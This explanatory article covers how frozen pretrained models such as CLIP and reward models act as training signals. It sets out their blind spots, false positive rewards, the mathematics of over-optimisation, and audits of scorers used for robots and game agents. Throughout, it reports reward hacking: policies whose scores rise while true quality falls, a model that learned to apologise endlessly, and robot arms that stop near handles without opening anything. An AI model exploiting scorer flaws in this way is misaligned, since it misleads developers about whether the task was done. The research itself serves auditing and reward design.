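# Biases and auditing of frozen pretrained models used as reward or scoring functions

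## How a fixed pretrained model becomes a training signal

A frozen scorer is a machine-learning model whose weights stay fixed while developers use its output as the score that another model is trained to raise. Usually, one laboratory has already trained the scorer on a large body of text or images for a general purpose, such as matching pictures to captions or predicting the next word, and a second team uses it to judge the outputs of the model they want to train. Teams have done this with chatbots, image generators and simulated robots. This saves a great deal of human labelling, but the model being trained gets better at whatever the score rewards, even where the score is wrong.

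The usual setting is reinforcement learning. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a framework for agents that learn from experience to maximise a single number, the reward. Practitioners call the model being trained the policy. For a language model, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Training is a loop in which the policy produces answers, the scorer gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that, unlike in learning by imitation, the policy learns from samples of its own current behaviour. The answers that reach the scorer therefore keep changing as training goes on.

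Many scorers use an encoder, a network that turns a text or an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Geometrically, an embedding is an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and inputs with related content tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Developers use it to estimate how similar two inputs are in meaning, with varying accuracy.

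### Three kinds of frozen scorer

The simplest option is to use a pretrained model as it is. CLIP, for example, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give pictures and their captions similar embeddings. *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (2022) tests rating a photograph by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embedding of the words "Good photo". This tracked human ratings poorly, but adding a second prompt with the opposite meaning improved it considerably. A language model can also provide a score by answering a fixed question. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, evaluate matches between images and captions by asking a model whether the figure shows the text and using the probability of "Yes".

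A developer can also keep an encoder frozen and train a small network, the head, to turn the encoder's embeddings into scores. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues for this design. Its typical head has fewer than 0.6 million parameters and takes an embedding of 2,048 numbers as input. Training the head on 10,000 samples and evaluating it on 4,000 took 28 seconds on a CPU, compared with 4,755 seconds on a GPU for the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B. The small heads matched scorers built from whole language models on harmlessness data, but on helpfulness data they fell behind the Gemma-2B scorers, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

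The most common scorer for chatbots is the reward model. The developer starts from a pretrained language model (the base model), gives it an output layer that returns one number, and fine-tunes it on comparisons in which somebody has marked the better of two answers. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer y beats answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores and equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))), where r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The developer then freezes the fine-tuned model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that researchers had paid less attention to reward models than to the language models they help to train.

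The most obvious reason to use a fixed pretrained model is that a training run may need scores for millions of outputs, more than people can supply. A pretrained model used as it is needs only a description of the goal, with no labels for the new task, while a head or a reward model needs labels only for its initial training. Freezing the model also keeps the score for a given output the same throughout training, so developers can compare checkpoints. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), keeping a reward model accurate throughout would require retraining it after every policy update, which is not computationally feasible.

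### Inductive bias, blind spot, false positive reward

An inductive bias is a systematic tendency in how a model generalises, and it comes from the model's architecture, objective and training data. Every model that generalises has one, and whether it helps depends on the task. Klissarov and colleagues make this point about methods that split tasks into subtasks, which speed up learning when the split suits the problem and can slow it when the split fits badly. Text encoders learn to represent words from the words around them, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the high cosine similarity between "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" to this tendency.

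That is tolerable in a search engine, since both sentences are about going to school, but it is a blind spot in a scorer that has to check whether an instruction survived a rewrite. A blind spot is a difference that matters for the goal but changes the score little or not at all. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check that flagged a rewrite when its cosine similarity to the original instruction fell below 0.60. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", each followed by the same condition, scored 0.9608. The check passed every rewrite, both the 15 faithful ones and the 56 that broke the meaning. The audit is small, with one author and ten pairs per test condition, and it does not show that encoders in general fail this way. Once Frias matched the amount of shared wording, the best two of nine configurations distinguished reversals from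 paraphrases fairly well.

A false positive reward is a high score for an output that does not meet the goal. Blind spots cause some of these. If a rewrite that keeps "withhold" earns a high score, one that substitutes "administer" earns nearly the same. A false positive can also occur when the model responds too strongly to a feature it does detect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy came to apologise so persistently that the training run collapsed. An inductive bias is a property of a model and exists before anyone has a goal for the model. A blind spot exists only relative to a goal and concerns two inputs that differ in a way relevant to that goal, whereas a false positive reward concerns one output.

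In reward hacking, the score rises over a training run while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked this in a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, the model's accuracy on a larger pool of 320 questions had fallen by 0.43, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

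### Two inputs with one embedding

In the simplest case, an encoder's blind spot affects the trained policy because the encoder gives two different inputs the same embedding. The score of an input x is h(e(x)), where e(x) is its embedding and h is the head. If e(x₁) = e(x₂), then h(e(x₁)) = h(e(x₂)) for any h, so neither a deeper head nor more labels can separate the two inputs. If people label them differently, the head can only give both the same compromise score. A policy trained on this score gets no information about which of the two to produce.

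Two embeddings rarely coincide exactly, so near-coincidence matters more in practice. For embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c), which is about 0.32 at c = 0.95. A head can amplify a gap of that size if its training labels include enough such pairs for it to learn which differences to amplify. Few label sets include enough unless someone has deliberately looked for these pairs.

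*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for CLIP's blind spots by collecting pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. It used these to build a test of 150 pairs with simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, while most of the multimodal language models then available did worse than guessing. The failures fell into nine visual patterns, and larger CLIP models improved on only two of them. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP encoders and got better results on a benchmark of such pairs, but a developer who froze an older encoder still has its blind spots.

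The argument applies to the vector that the head reads, which may hold less information than the encoder computed. Li and colleagues tested this with a single frozen CLIP image encoder. CLIP's own score uses one summary vector per image, and on a set of left/right pairs it matched both images to their captions 1.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model that uses 576 vectors from the same encoder, one for each patch of the image, reached 93.2%. They also trained a version of LLaVA on the summary vector alone, which reached 8.7%, while a comparable version trained on the patch vectors reached 68.9%. The encoder's patch vectors therefore contained left/right information that this training could not recover from the summary vector.

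Sometimes a blind spot comes from the cosine score rather than the encoder. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that the word "not" shifts the text embeddings of a CLIP-type model by 31% of their length, in a fairly consistent direction. The embeddings therefore contain information about negation that the raw cosine score fails to use. A trained head on the same encoder might use it, which is a reason to expect more blind spots from the raw score. The argument does not strictly apply to reward models, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings themselves, although Christian and colleagues find that preferences from the base model survive fine-tuning.

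### What training does with an overrated output

A blind spot withholds information from the policy. Overrating does more harm, and the size of the harm follows from the objective that developers commonly use. They ask for a high average reward but charge for moving away from the starting policy:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. It is zero when nothing has changed. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Christian and colleagues give as:

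π_r(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y))

Here x is the prompt, y is an output and r(x,y) is its score. π_base(y|x) is the probability of y before training, and π_r(y|x) is its probability at the optimum. "Base" refers to the policy's starting point, which need not be the base model of the reward model. The sign ∝ means that each value is divided by the total over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring outputs. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that β = 0 returns the starting policy, and that as β grows without limit, only the highest-scoring outputs among those the starting policy could produce remain.

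*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that π_r is the unique optimum by rewriting the objective as a constant minus (1/β) times the KL divergence between the candidate policy and π_r. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal. Real training runs stop early and only approximate this optimum.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another shows that the new odds between them are the old odds times e^(β × score difference). *GARDO* (2025) uses this ratio to explain reward hacking, but its β divides the reward, so a larger β there gives the reward less influence. If two outputs have equal scores, their odds don't change, so training never corrects a mistake that the scorer cannot detect at all. If both outputs score well, training makes both more common.

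Now suppose that 1% of the policy's outputs are flawed and that the scorer gives each of them Δ more than it gives the sound ones. Let the sound outputs all have about the same score, to keep the arithmetic simple. The share of flawed outputs after training is

0.01 · e^(βΔ) / (0.01 · e^(βΔ) + 0.99)

which is about 17% for βΔ = 3, 60% for βΔ = 5 and 97% for βΔ = 8. The halfway point comes at βΔ ≈ 4.6. Rarity gives less protection than one might hope. If only one output in a million were flawed, the halfway point would move to about 13.8, so a flaw ten thousand times rarer needs only three times the push. Nor does the KL charge forbid the outcome. Moving all probability onto the flawed 1% costs ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), well within the range that experiments on reward models cover.

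Best-of-n sampling has the same effect without any training. The developer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If 1% of outputs are flawed and these always outscore sound ones, the chance of keeping a flawed output is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 500.

A scorer like this can pass the usual test beforehand, which is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the scorer ranks the better output higher. If pairs are drawn at random from the starting policy, just under 2% of them contain one flawed output and one sound one. A scorer that gets all of those pairs wrong and every other pair right has a pairwise accuracy of 98%, yet at βΔ = 8 it yields a policy in which 97% of outputs are flawed. Nobody would notice the extra two points of error on a benchmark where the scorer already misses a quarter of the pairs for ordinary reasons.

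*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar toy example, in which an output with 2% probability has the lowest quality and the highest reward, yet reward correlates positively with quality before optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good predictions on the outputs that supplied the training data do not guarantee good predictions on the different outputs that an optimised policy produces. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares, in theory, scorers that reverse the ranking among the best answers with scorers that reverse it among the worst, and concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. This fits the formula, because the exponential puts nearly all the weight on that region. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model, however accurate,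 trains a policy slowly if its scores barely vary over the policy's outputs.

### Over-optimisation measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and held back 10% for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold model's scores throughout.

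The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method, and b determines how steep the decline is. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b). The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where d is about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, though only those two sizes were tested.

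Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score falls. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, the expected gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall. The decline therefore needs another cause, and they attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. A toy model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the rise and fall with only five possible outputs and a scorer that overrates two rare bad ones. Weak optimisation mostly shifts probability among the common outputs, while stronger optimisation shifts it to the rare ones. The true reward starts at 0.31, climbs to about 0.67 and drops back to 0.40 under strong optimisation.

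A 2022 paper cast doubt on the standard practice of adding a KL penalty. The penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. The paper cautioned that this might depend on its settings. It also acknowledged a larger limit, that its gold model could not reveal errors that human labellers would make themselves.

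Later work has mostly extended the finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits well for methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same pattern for newer reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Their advantage on validation tasks shrinks, and often reverses, once a policy trains against them. As a remedy, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reweights the existing comparisons towards the current policy's outputs and retrains the reward model at intervals. This reached a higher final reward than the standard method without new labels, but the scorer no longer stays fixed.

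Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). More optimisation helps until K reaches roughly log M, beyond which the data cannot support it. They checked the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and found a close fit, though for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted about as well. Under this rule, adding data increases the gain only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as they did, raises √log M by only 40%. Their experiments reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model, with no policy training and no human preferences, so the rule has not yet been tested under the conditions in which developers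 would use it.

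## CLIP as the reward for a simulated humanoid robot

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to take up poses such as kneeling. Its only reward was how well a picture of the robot matched a sentence describing the pose, as scored by a frozen CLIP model. Of the eight poses tested, the robot managed five every time, one in most episodes and two never. The team attributed two of the three shortfalls to the CLIP models of 2023 and expected larger models to overcome most such limits. Later measurements of image-text encoders can help check that expectation.

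### How CLIP learns to match pictures with sentences

OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million images from the internet with their captions, as *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) recounts. Training proceeds in batches of pictures and captions, and the loss falls as each picture's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption than to the others. For picture i, with embedding uᵢ, the loss is

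−log( e^(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) )

where vⱼ is the embedding of caption j, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way. Researchers call this contrastive training. Afterwards CLIP can score any picture against any sentence, including sentences that never occurred in its training data.

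### From a sentence to a reward

Rocamonde and colleagues rendered the simulation as an image at each time step. The reward was the cosine similarity between that image and a fixed description of the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". If g is the embedding of the description and z the embedding of the image, both scaled to length 1, the reward is g · z, and the description is embedded only once. During training, the system collected images, scored them in batches of 3,200 and passed the rewards to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous movements. Because each image is scored separately, the policy gets the most reward by reaching a high-scoring pose quickly and holding it.

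A raw cosine also depends on things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the look of the background. To reduce their influence, the team proposed goal-baseline regularisation. It needs another sentence that describes the scene without the goal, here "a humanoid robot", with embedding b. Let L be the line through b and g, and proj(z) the point on L nearest to z. The new reward is

R(z) = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj(z) + (1 − α) · z − g ‖²

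and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At α = 0 this gives back the plain cosine, because ‖z − g‖² = 2 − 2 cos(z, g) for vectors of length 1. The effect of α is easier to see after splitting z into p = proj(z) and the remainder q = z − p, which is at right angles to L. The formula then becomes

R(z) = 1 − ½ ( ‖p − g‖² + (1 − α)² ‖q‖² )

The remainder counts in full at α = 0, a quarter as much at α = 0.5 and not at all at α = 1. At α = 1, only the frame's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" matters. Rocamonde and colleagues note that this direction may not capture everything relevant to the task, so they tuned α. Most intermediate values did better than 0 or 1. The method only reweights what the embedding contains, so it cannot recover information the encoder leaves out.

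### What worked and what failed

The first experiments used two textbook control problems. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the CLIP reward was highest when the pole was upright, and training succeeded. The experiment left out the rule that ends an episode when the pole falls, because under that rule any positive reward teaches balancing, since longer episodes accumulate more reward. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach a hilltop, training failed with the standard line-drawing graphics. With a realistic mountain and car, the agent succeeded in every episode for most values of α.

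For the humanoid, the researchers used the largest public CLIP model, ViT-bigG-14, with α = 0 and the first prompt they tried for each pose. Training ran for 10 million steps. They selected the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward from four runs per pose, and one of them watched 100 episodes from it. An episode was a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for arms crossed and standing on one leg. These figures describe one selected policy per pose, so they are weak evidence of how often a new training run would work.

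The simulator's graphics also affected the success rate. With the original textures, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. For the same task and sentence, more realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. CLIP was trained on photographs and other web images, so schematic renderings are unlike the pictures it learned from.

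Rocamonde and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failures. Standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the humanoid's feet are round, in which case a perfect scorer would have failed too. Hands on hips and arms crossed look much like plain standing, and they conjecture that CLIP cannot distinguish such small differences in pose. If so, the fault is in CLIP, and a policy that only stands collects nearly the full reward. They also tried regularisation on all three poses, with α at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, but it did not help, and the larger values made the results worse.

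Both explanations remain conjectures. A developer could test the one about CLIP by posing the humanoid by hand with its arms crossed and comparing the score with the score for plain standing. If crossed arms scored clearly higher, the problem would be in the learning algorithm rather than in CLIP, perhaps because the algorithm never found the pose.

### An audit score that did not predict success

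Training a policy for every candidate scorer is expensive, so the team also wanted a test that needs no training. They used the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which measures how far apart two reward functions are:

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards after a correction that removes terms that cannot affect which policy is best. When the reward depends only on the state reached, as here, the correction only subtracts a constant, so it does not change ρ. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite rewards.

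For kneeling, the true reward is 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere, and an author supplied these values by labelling frames. If a share p of the frames show the goal, the correlation is

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (mean CLIP score of goal frames − mean CLIP score of other frames) / (standard deviation of all CLIP scores)

so EPIC measures how well the scorer separates kneeling from everything else, on average over the labelled frames.

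Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models. The EPIC distance to the human labels fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, and regularisation reduced it further, most of all for the small models. Policies trained with the three smaller models, RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, all had a 0% success rate, while those trained with ViT-bigG-14 had a 100% success rate. The EPIC distance showed no matching jump between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, and Rocamonde and colleagues say that the point at which training starts to work is hard to predict. The experiment covers a single pose with two training runs per model, so the jump in success could occur at a different model size for another pose.

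The choice of frames may account for part of the gap. All of them came from the best training run that used the largest of the four models as the reward. The smaller models were therefore tested on frames from a policy that was learning to kneel under another model's reward, and not on any odd poses that policies trained on their own rewards would have reached.

Averaging can also hide a wrong pose that scores higher than the goal, so the paper goes too far in stating that the quality of the best policy under the CLIP reward depends entirely on the correlation ρ. Suppose half of all frames show the goal and score 0.30, 49% show something else and score 0.20, and 1% show a wrong pose that scores 0.35. Then ρ is about 0.96 and the EPIC distance about 0.15, which is an excellent result, but a policy that can reach and hold the wrong pose will do so because it scores highest.

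An offline test worked better in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023), in which a Google DeepMind team trained agents in a virtual house and on an emulated Android phone. The team also used a frozen CLIP model, but compared the goal sentence with descriptions of other goals and gave a reward of 1 only when the probability of the correct goal passed a threshold. On a fixed set of recorded episodes from the house, rewards became more accurate as model size rose from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and agents trained with the more accurate models did better. The team saw no reward hacking within its training budget, although the CLIP reward still differed systematically from the true one. In both studies, the scorer that did best offline also trained the best policy, but neither gives an offline score above which training reliably works.

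### Known blind spots of image-text encoders

The humanoid's trouble with its arms fits a weakness that researchers had already measured in CLIP. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a test of more than 50,000 cases, in many of which a model must choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time for spatial relations, 61% for verbs, and 62% when the captions swapped properties between objects.

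Their explanation starts with the training objective. They shuffled the words in captions, or cut images into pieces and rearranged them, and found that most models could still match images to captions almost as well on two standard datasets. Few other captions in a batch mention both a horse and grass, so those two nouns are usually enough to find the right one. Contrastive training therefore does little to teach a model that the horse is eating the grass and not the reverse. The same reasoning suggests why crossed arms would have little effect on the embedding, since hardly any batch contains two captions that differ only in the position of someone's arms.

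Larger CLIP text encoders may not encode spatial relations any better. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compared encoders with 512 and 768 dimensions and found no improvement.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* identifies nine visual patterns that CLIP confuses, including orientation, viewpoint, counting and the position of objects, all of which a robot's reward might depend on. It also found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two multimodal language models built on CLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7.

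Negation causes larger errors. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave models an image and four descriptions that differed in what they said was present or absent. On one set of photographs, CLIP answered 82% of the questions correctly when the right description said something was present, but 3% when it said something was absent. Guessing would give 25%, so the error is systematic. Most models often picked a description that said a visible object was absent, presumably because the description named the object. A developer who writes a goal containing "no" or "without", which are common in safety requirements, may therefore reward what the goal rules out.

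Written words in an image can override the rest of the picture. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 encoders on 1,162 photographs, taken by nine people, of objects next to a handwritten note naming something else, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Each encoder had to match the image to either the object or the word, and the object was the correct answer. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same images with the writing covered. For one of OpenAI's CLIP models, it fell from 99% to 34%. The simulated humanoid had no way to write, but a robot that could bring a label into the camera's view might raise its score without doing the task. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests a related case, in which somebody else puts misleading stickers in a household robot's surroundings.

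### Does scale remove the problem?

Rocamonde and colleagues describe rewards from CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM), as "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough". Their kneeling result supports this, but comparisons within encoder families on the blind-spot tests mostly do not.

| Test | Smaller encoder | Larger encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling (Rocamonde and colleagues) | ViT-H-14: 0% | ViT-bigG-14: 100% |
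| Nine visual patterns (*Eyes Wide Shut?*) | MetaCLIP ViT-L-14: 23.7% | MetaCLIP ViT-H-14: 25.2% |
| Handwritten words (Westerhoff and colleagues) | ViT-B-32: 74.7% | ViT-bigG-14: 70.9% |

The model in the last row has the same architecture as the humanoid's scorer, and handwritten words mislead it slightly more often than they mislead a far smaller model trained on the same data. Alhamoud and colleagues found that models handled negation no better when they grew from 86 million to 632 million parameters, or when they used two newer designs, SigLIP and AIMV2. Kneeling changes the robot's whole outline, while crossing its arms barely changes it, so scale may have helped with coarse differences but not with fine ones.

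The best evidence on newer encoders comes from *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026). Earlier tests often paired quite different photographs, so a model could pass from differences in the scene alone. *CompoSET* uses 80 generated scenes, edited one thing at a time, such as a colour, a count or a pose, to give 1,776 pairs of images with matching captions. The two images in a pair differ in only 8% of their pixels on average, and a CLIP model gave them a cosine similarity of 0.986. An encoder passes if both correct combinations of image and caption score higher than both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible rankings of the four scores meet this condition, so random guessing would pass 16.7% of the time.

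None of the 22 encoders beat guessing on the full test. The best, a SigLIP 2 model, scored 13.9%, compared with 4.4% for a small original CLIP. Size alone made little difference. Among CLIP models trained on the same two billion images, ViT-B/16 scored 7.8% and the much larger ViT-H/14 scored 8.4%. On changes of pose, the edit closest to the humanoid's failures, scores averaged 10.4% with short captions and 5.3% with long ones. A reward uses only half of this test, because it ranks many frames against one fixed sentence. On that half, the best encoder passed 29.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

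Training data mattered more than size in some of these tests. DreamLIP, a small encoder trained on unusually detailed captions, came within a fraction of a point of the best result in Delisle and Perona's test. It also scored 18.6% on pairs in which two objects swap colours, while the other 21 encoders scored 5.8% or less. Westerhoff and colleagues tested encoders of the same size on handwritten words and found results from 68% to 92%, depending on the training set.

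Scaling up the language model that reads the encoder's output looks more promising. In the handwriting test, the OpenAI encoder scored 34% by itself. The LLaVA models, which all use that encoder, scored 58% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o reached 97%. In Delisle and Perona's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 42.5% of 200 sampled pairs when asked to choose between two options at a time, although two smaller commercial models stayed below 16.7%. These results support a narrower version of the claim, in which large multimodal language models replace the cosine score. Those models need far more compute per frame, which matters when a single humanoid run takes 10 million steps.

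Models built for robotics can also give false positive rewards. *RoboReward* (2026) shows one such model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, giving full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of lying on it.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors affect training in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot policy to open the middle drawer of several, using the reward model Robometer, which scores video frames of an attempt. Successful attempts rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward was instead the simulator's own report of success, successful attempts rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by 1.6, within the margin of error.

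Robometer had looked sound beforehand because a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer attempts alone, the figure was 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because wrong drawers made up only about a sixth of the failures and the rest were easy to recognise. These figures imply that successes outscored the other failures about 91% of the time. The success rate during training would not have revealed the weakness either, because it was rising.

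## Scoring whether an agent or robot followed an instruction

A single picture is enough to judge a pose, but it may not show whether an agent followed an instruction such as "open the left door with the key". Such an instruction requires a change, often in several steps, and a picture may look much the same whether or not the agent took those steps. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used CLIP-style encoders to reward agents for following instructions in three games. On average, these agents did worse than agents that got no such reward.

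The games were Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game for which the team wrote 97 instructions; a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in a set of rooms in the right order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. In all three, the team made the game's own reward rare and added a second reward, the cosine similarity between the current instruction and the agent's behaviour. One version, Pixl2R, scored only the latest frame, while another, ELLM-, scored a stretch of recent play.

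Unlike the humanoid's CLIP model, these encoders were first fine-tuned on recordings of expert play paired with instructions. Huang and colleagues used 80,000 pairs for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge, then kept the encoders fixed while the agents trained. They also tried X-CLIP, which was trained on captioned video clips, but it did no better than CLIP, so they used CLIP for the agents.

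The scorer compares the agent's play with one instruction at a time and moves to the next once the rewards for the current one add up to 2.0. False rewards therefore reinforce the wrong behavior and also move the scorer on too early. An agent that earned 0.25 per step for something irrelevant would reach 2.0 in eight steps, and the scorer would go on to the next instruction as if the agent had carried out the current one.

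### Two faults of the similarity score

Huang and colleagues call the first fault "state entanglement". The score depends more on the wording of the instruction than on the state the agent's actions produce. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close together, and an agent that takes the wrong pill can earn nearly the full reward.

The second fault, composition insensitivity, concerns instructions with several parts. If the task is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, picking up the tool may score well on its own. The order of the steps may also have little effect on the score. The paper's example is an instruction to turn off machinery and then perform maintenance, where doing these steps in the wrong order could injure someone.

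A similar failure appeared in simulated robot arms. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, trained a policy to open a door, using a frozen image-text encoder as the reward. The gripper moved to where it would have been after opening the door, without touching the handle, and stayed there. In a window-closing task, it went to the window but also missed the handle. Fu and colleagues attributed such errors mainly to the difference between the encoder's training images and the simulator. They kept the encoder frozen and added a small trained network to each of its two outputs, so that frames from successful attempts would score higher than frames from failures. This training needs at least one successful attempt, so a second agent, trained only on the task's own reward, took turns controlling the arm until the two agents had produced some successes.

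### Manipulated pairs as an audit

To test for both faults, Huang and colleagues took recordings paired with matching instructions and changed either the recording or the instruction in each pair. They compared the scores of these manipulated pairs with those of matched pairs and of pairs in which the recording and instruction were unrelated. Any team with labelled recordings can run the same test without making or labelling new ones.

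| Change | How to make it | What a correct score does |
|---|---|---|
| Negated instruction | Turn "do X" into "do not do X" or "avoid X" | Falls |
| Reversed trajectory | Play the frames backwards | Falls, if the task has a direction |
| Swapped order | Join two recordings and their two instructions, then swap the order on one side | Falls, if the order matters |
| Truncated trajectory | Join two pairs, then drop the second recording | Falls |
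| Truncated instruction | Join two pairs, then drop the second instruction | Depends on whether extra actions count as a failure |
| Rephrased instruction | Say the same thing in other words | Stays about the same |

In all three games, the encoders gave manipulated pairs high scores, even though the team had used similar pairs as negative examples during fine-tuning. The weakness with negation fits what Alhamoud and colleagues found in CLIP.

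Truncating the instruction is a poor test. Huang and colleagues treat all manipulated pairs as failures, but an agent that does two things has usually also done the first of them, so a high score for a truncated instruction may be correct. A team that repeats the audit should report each type of change separately. It should also compare how much the score falls after a negation and after a harmless rephrasing, because a scorer that reacts equally to both is responding only to the change in wording.

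### What the agents learned

In Montezuma's Revenge, the first room requires the agent to fetch a key and leave. Maps of the rewards showed that agents received them across large areas of the room, including for falling off cliffs. In the other two games, where the view is not fixed, the team measured how many steps before or after the goal each reward came, and many came too early. In Minigrid, many also came too late or not at all, which the team attributes to the game's abstract shapes being unlike anything in CLIP's training data.

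For comparison, the team trained agents with DEIR, a bonus for seeing new things regardless of the instructions. They measured performance with a score that combines the success rates on the separate subtasks. Averaged over the three games, Pixl2R agents scored 49% below the DEIR agents and ELLM- agents 41% below. Agents with neither a bonus nor an encoder reward scored only 28% below, so on average agents did worse with an encoder reward than without one. Adding an encoder reward to DEIR also lowered performance. In Minigrid, adding the Pixl2R reward reduced the DEIR agents' score from 55.5 to 17.3.

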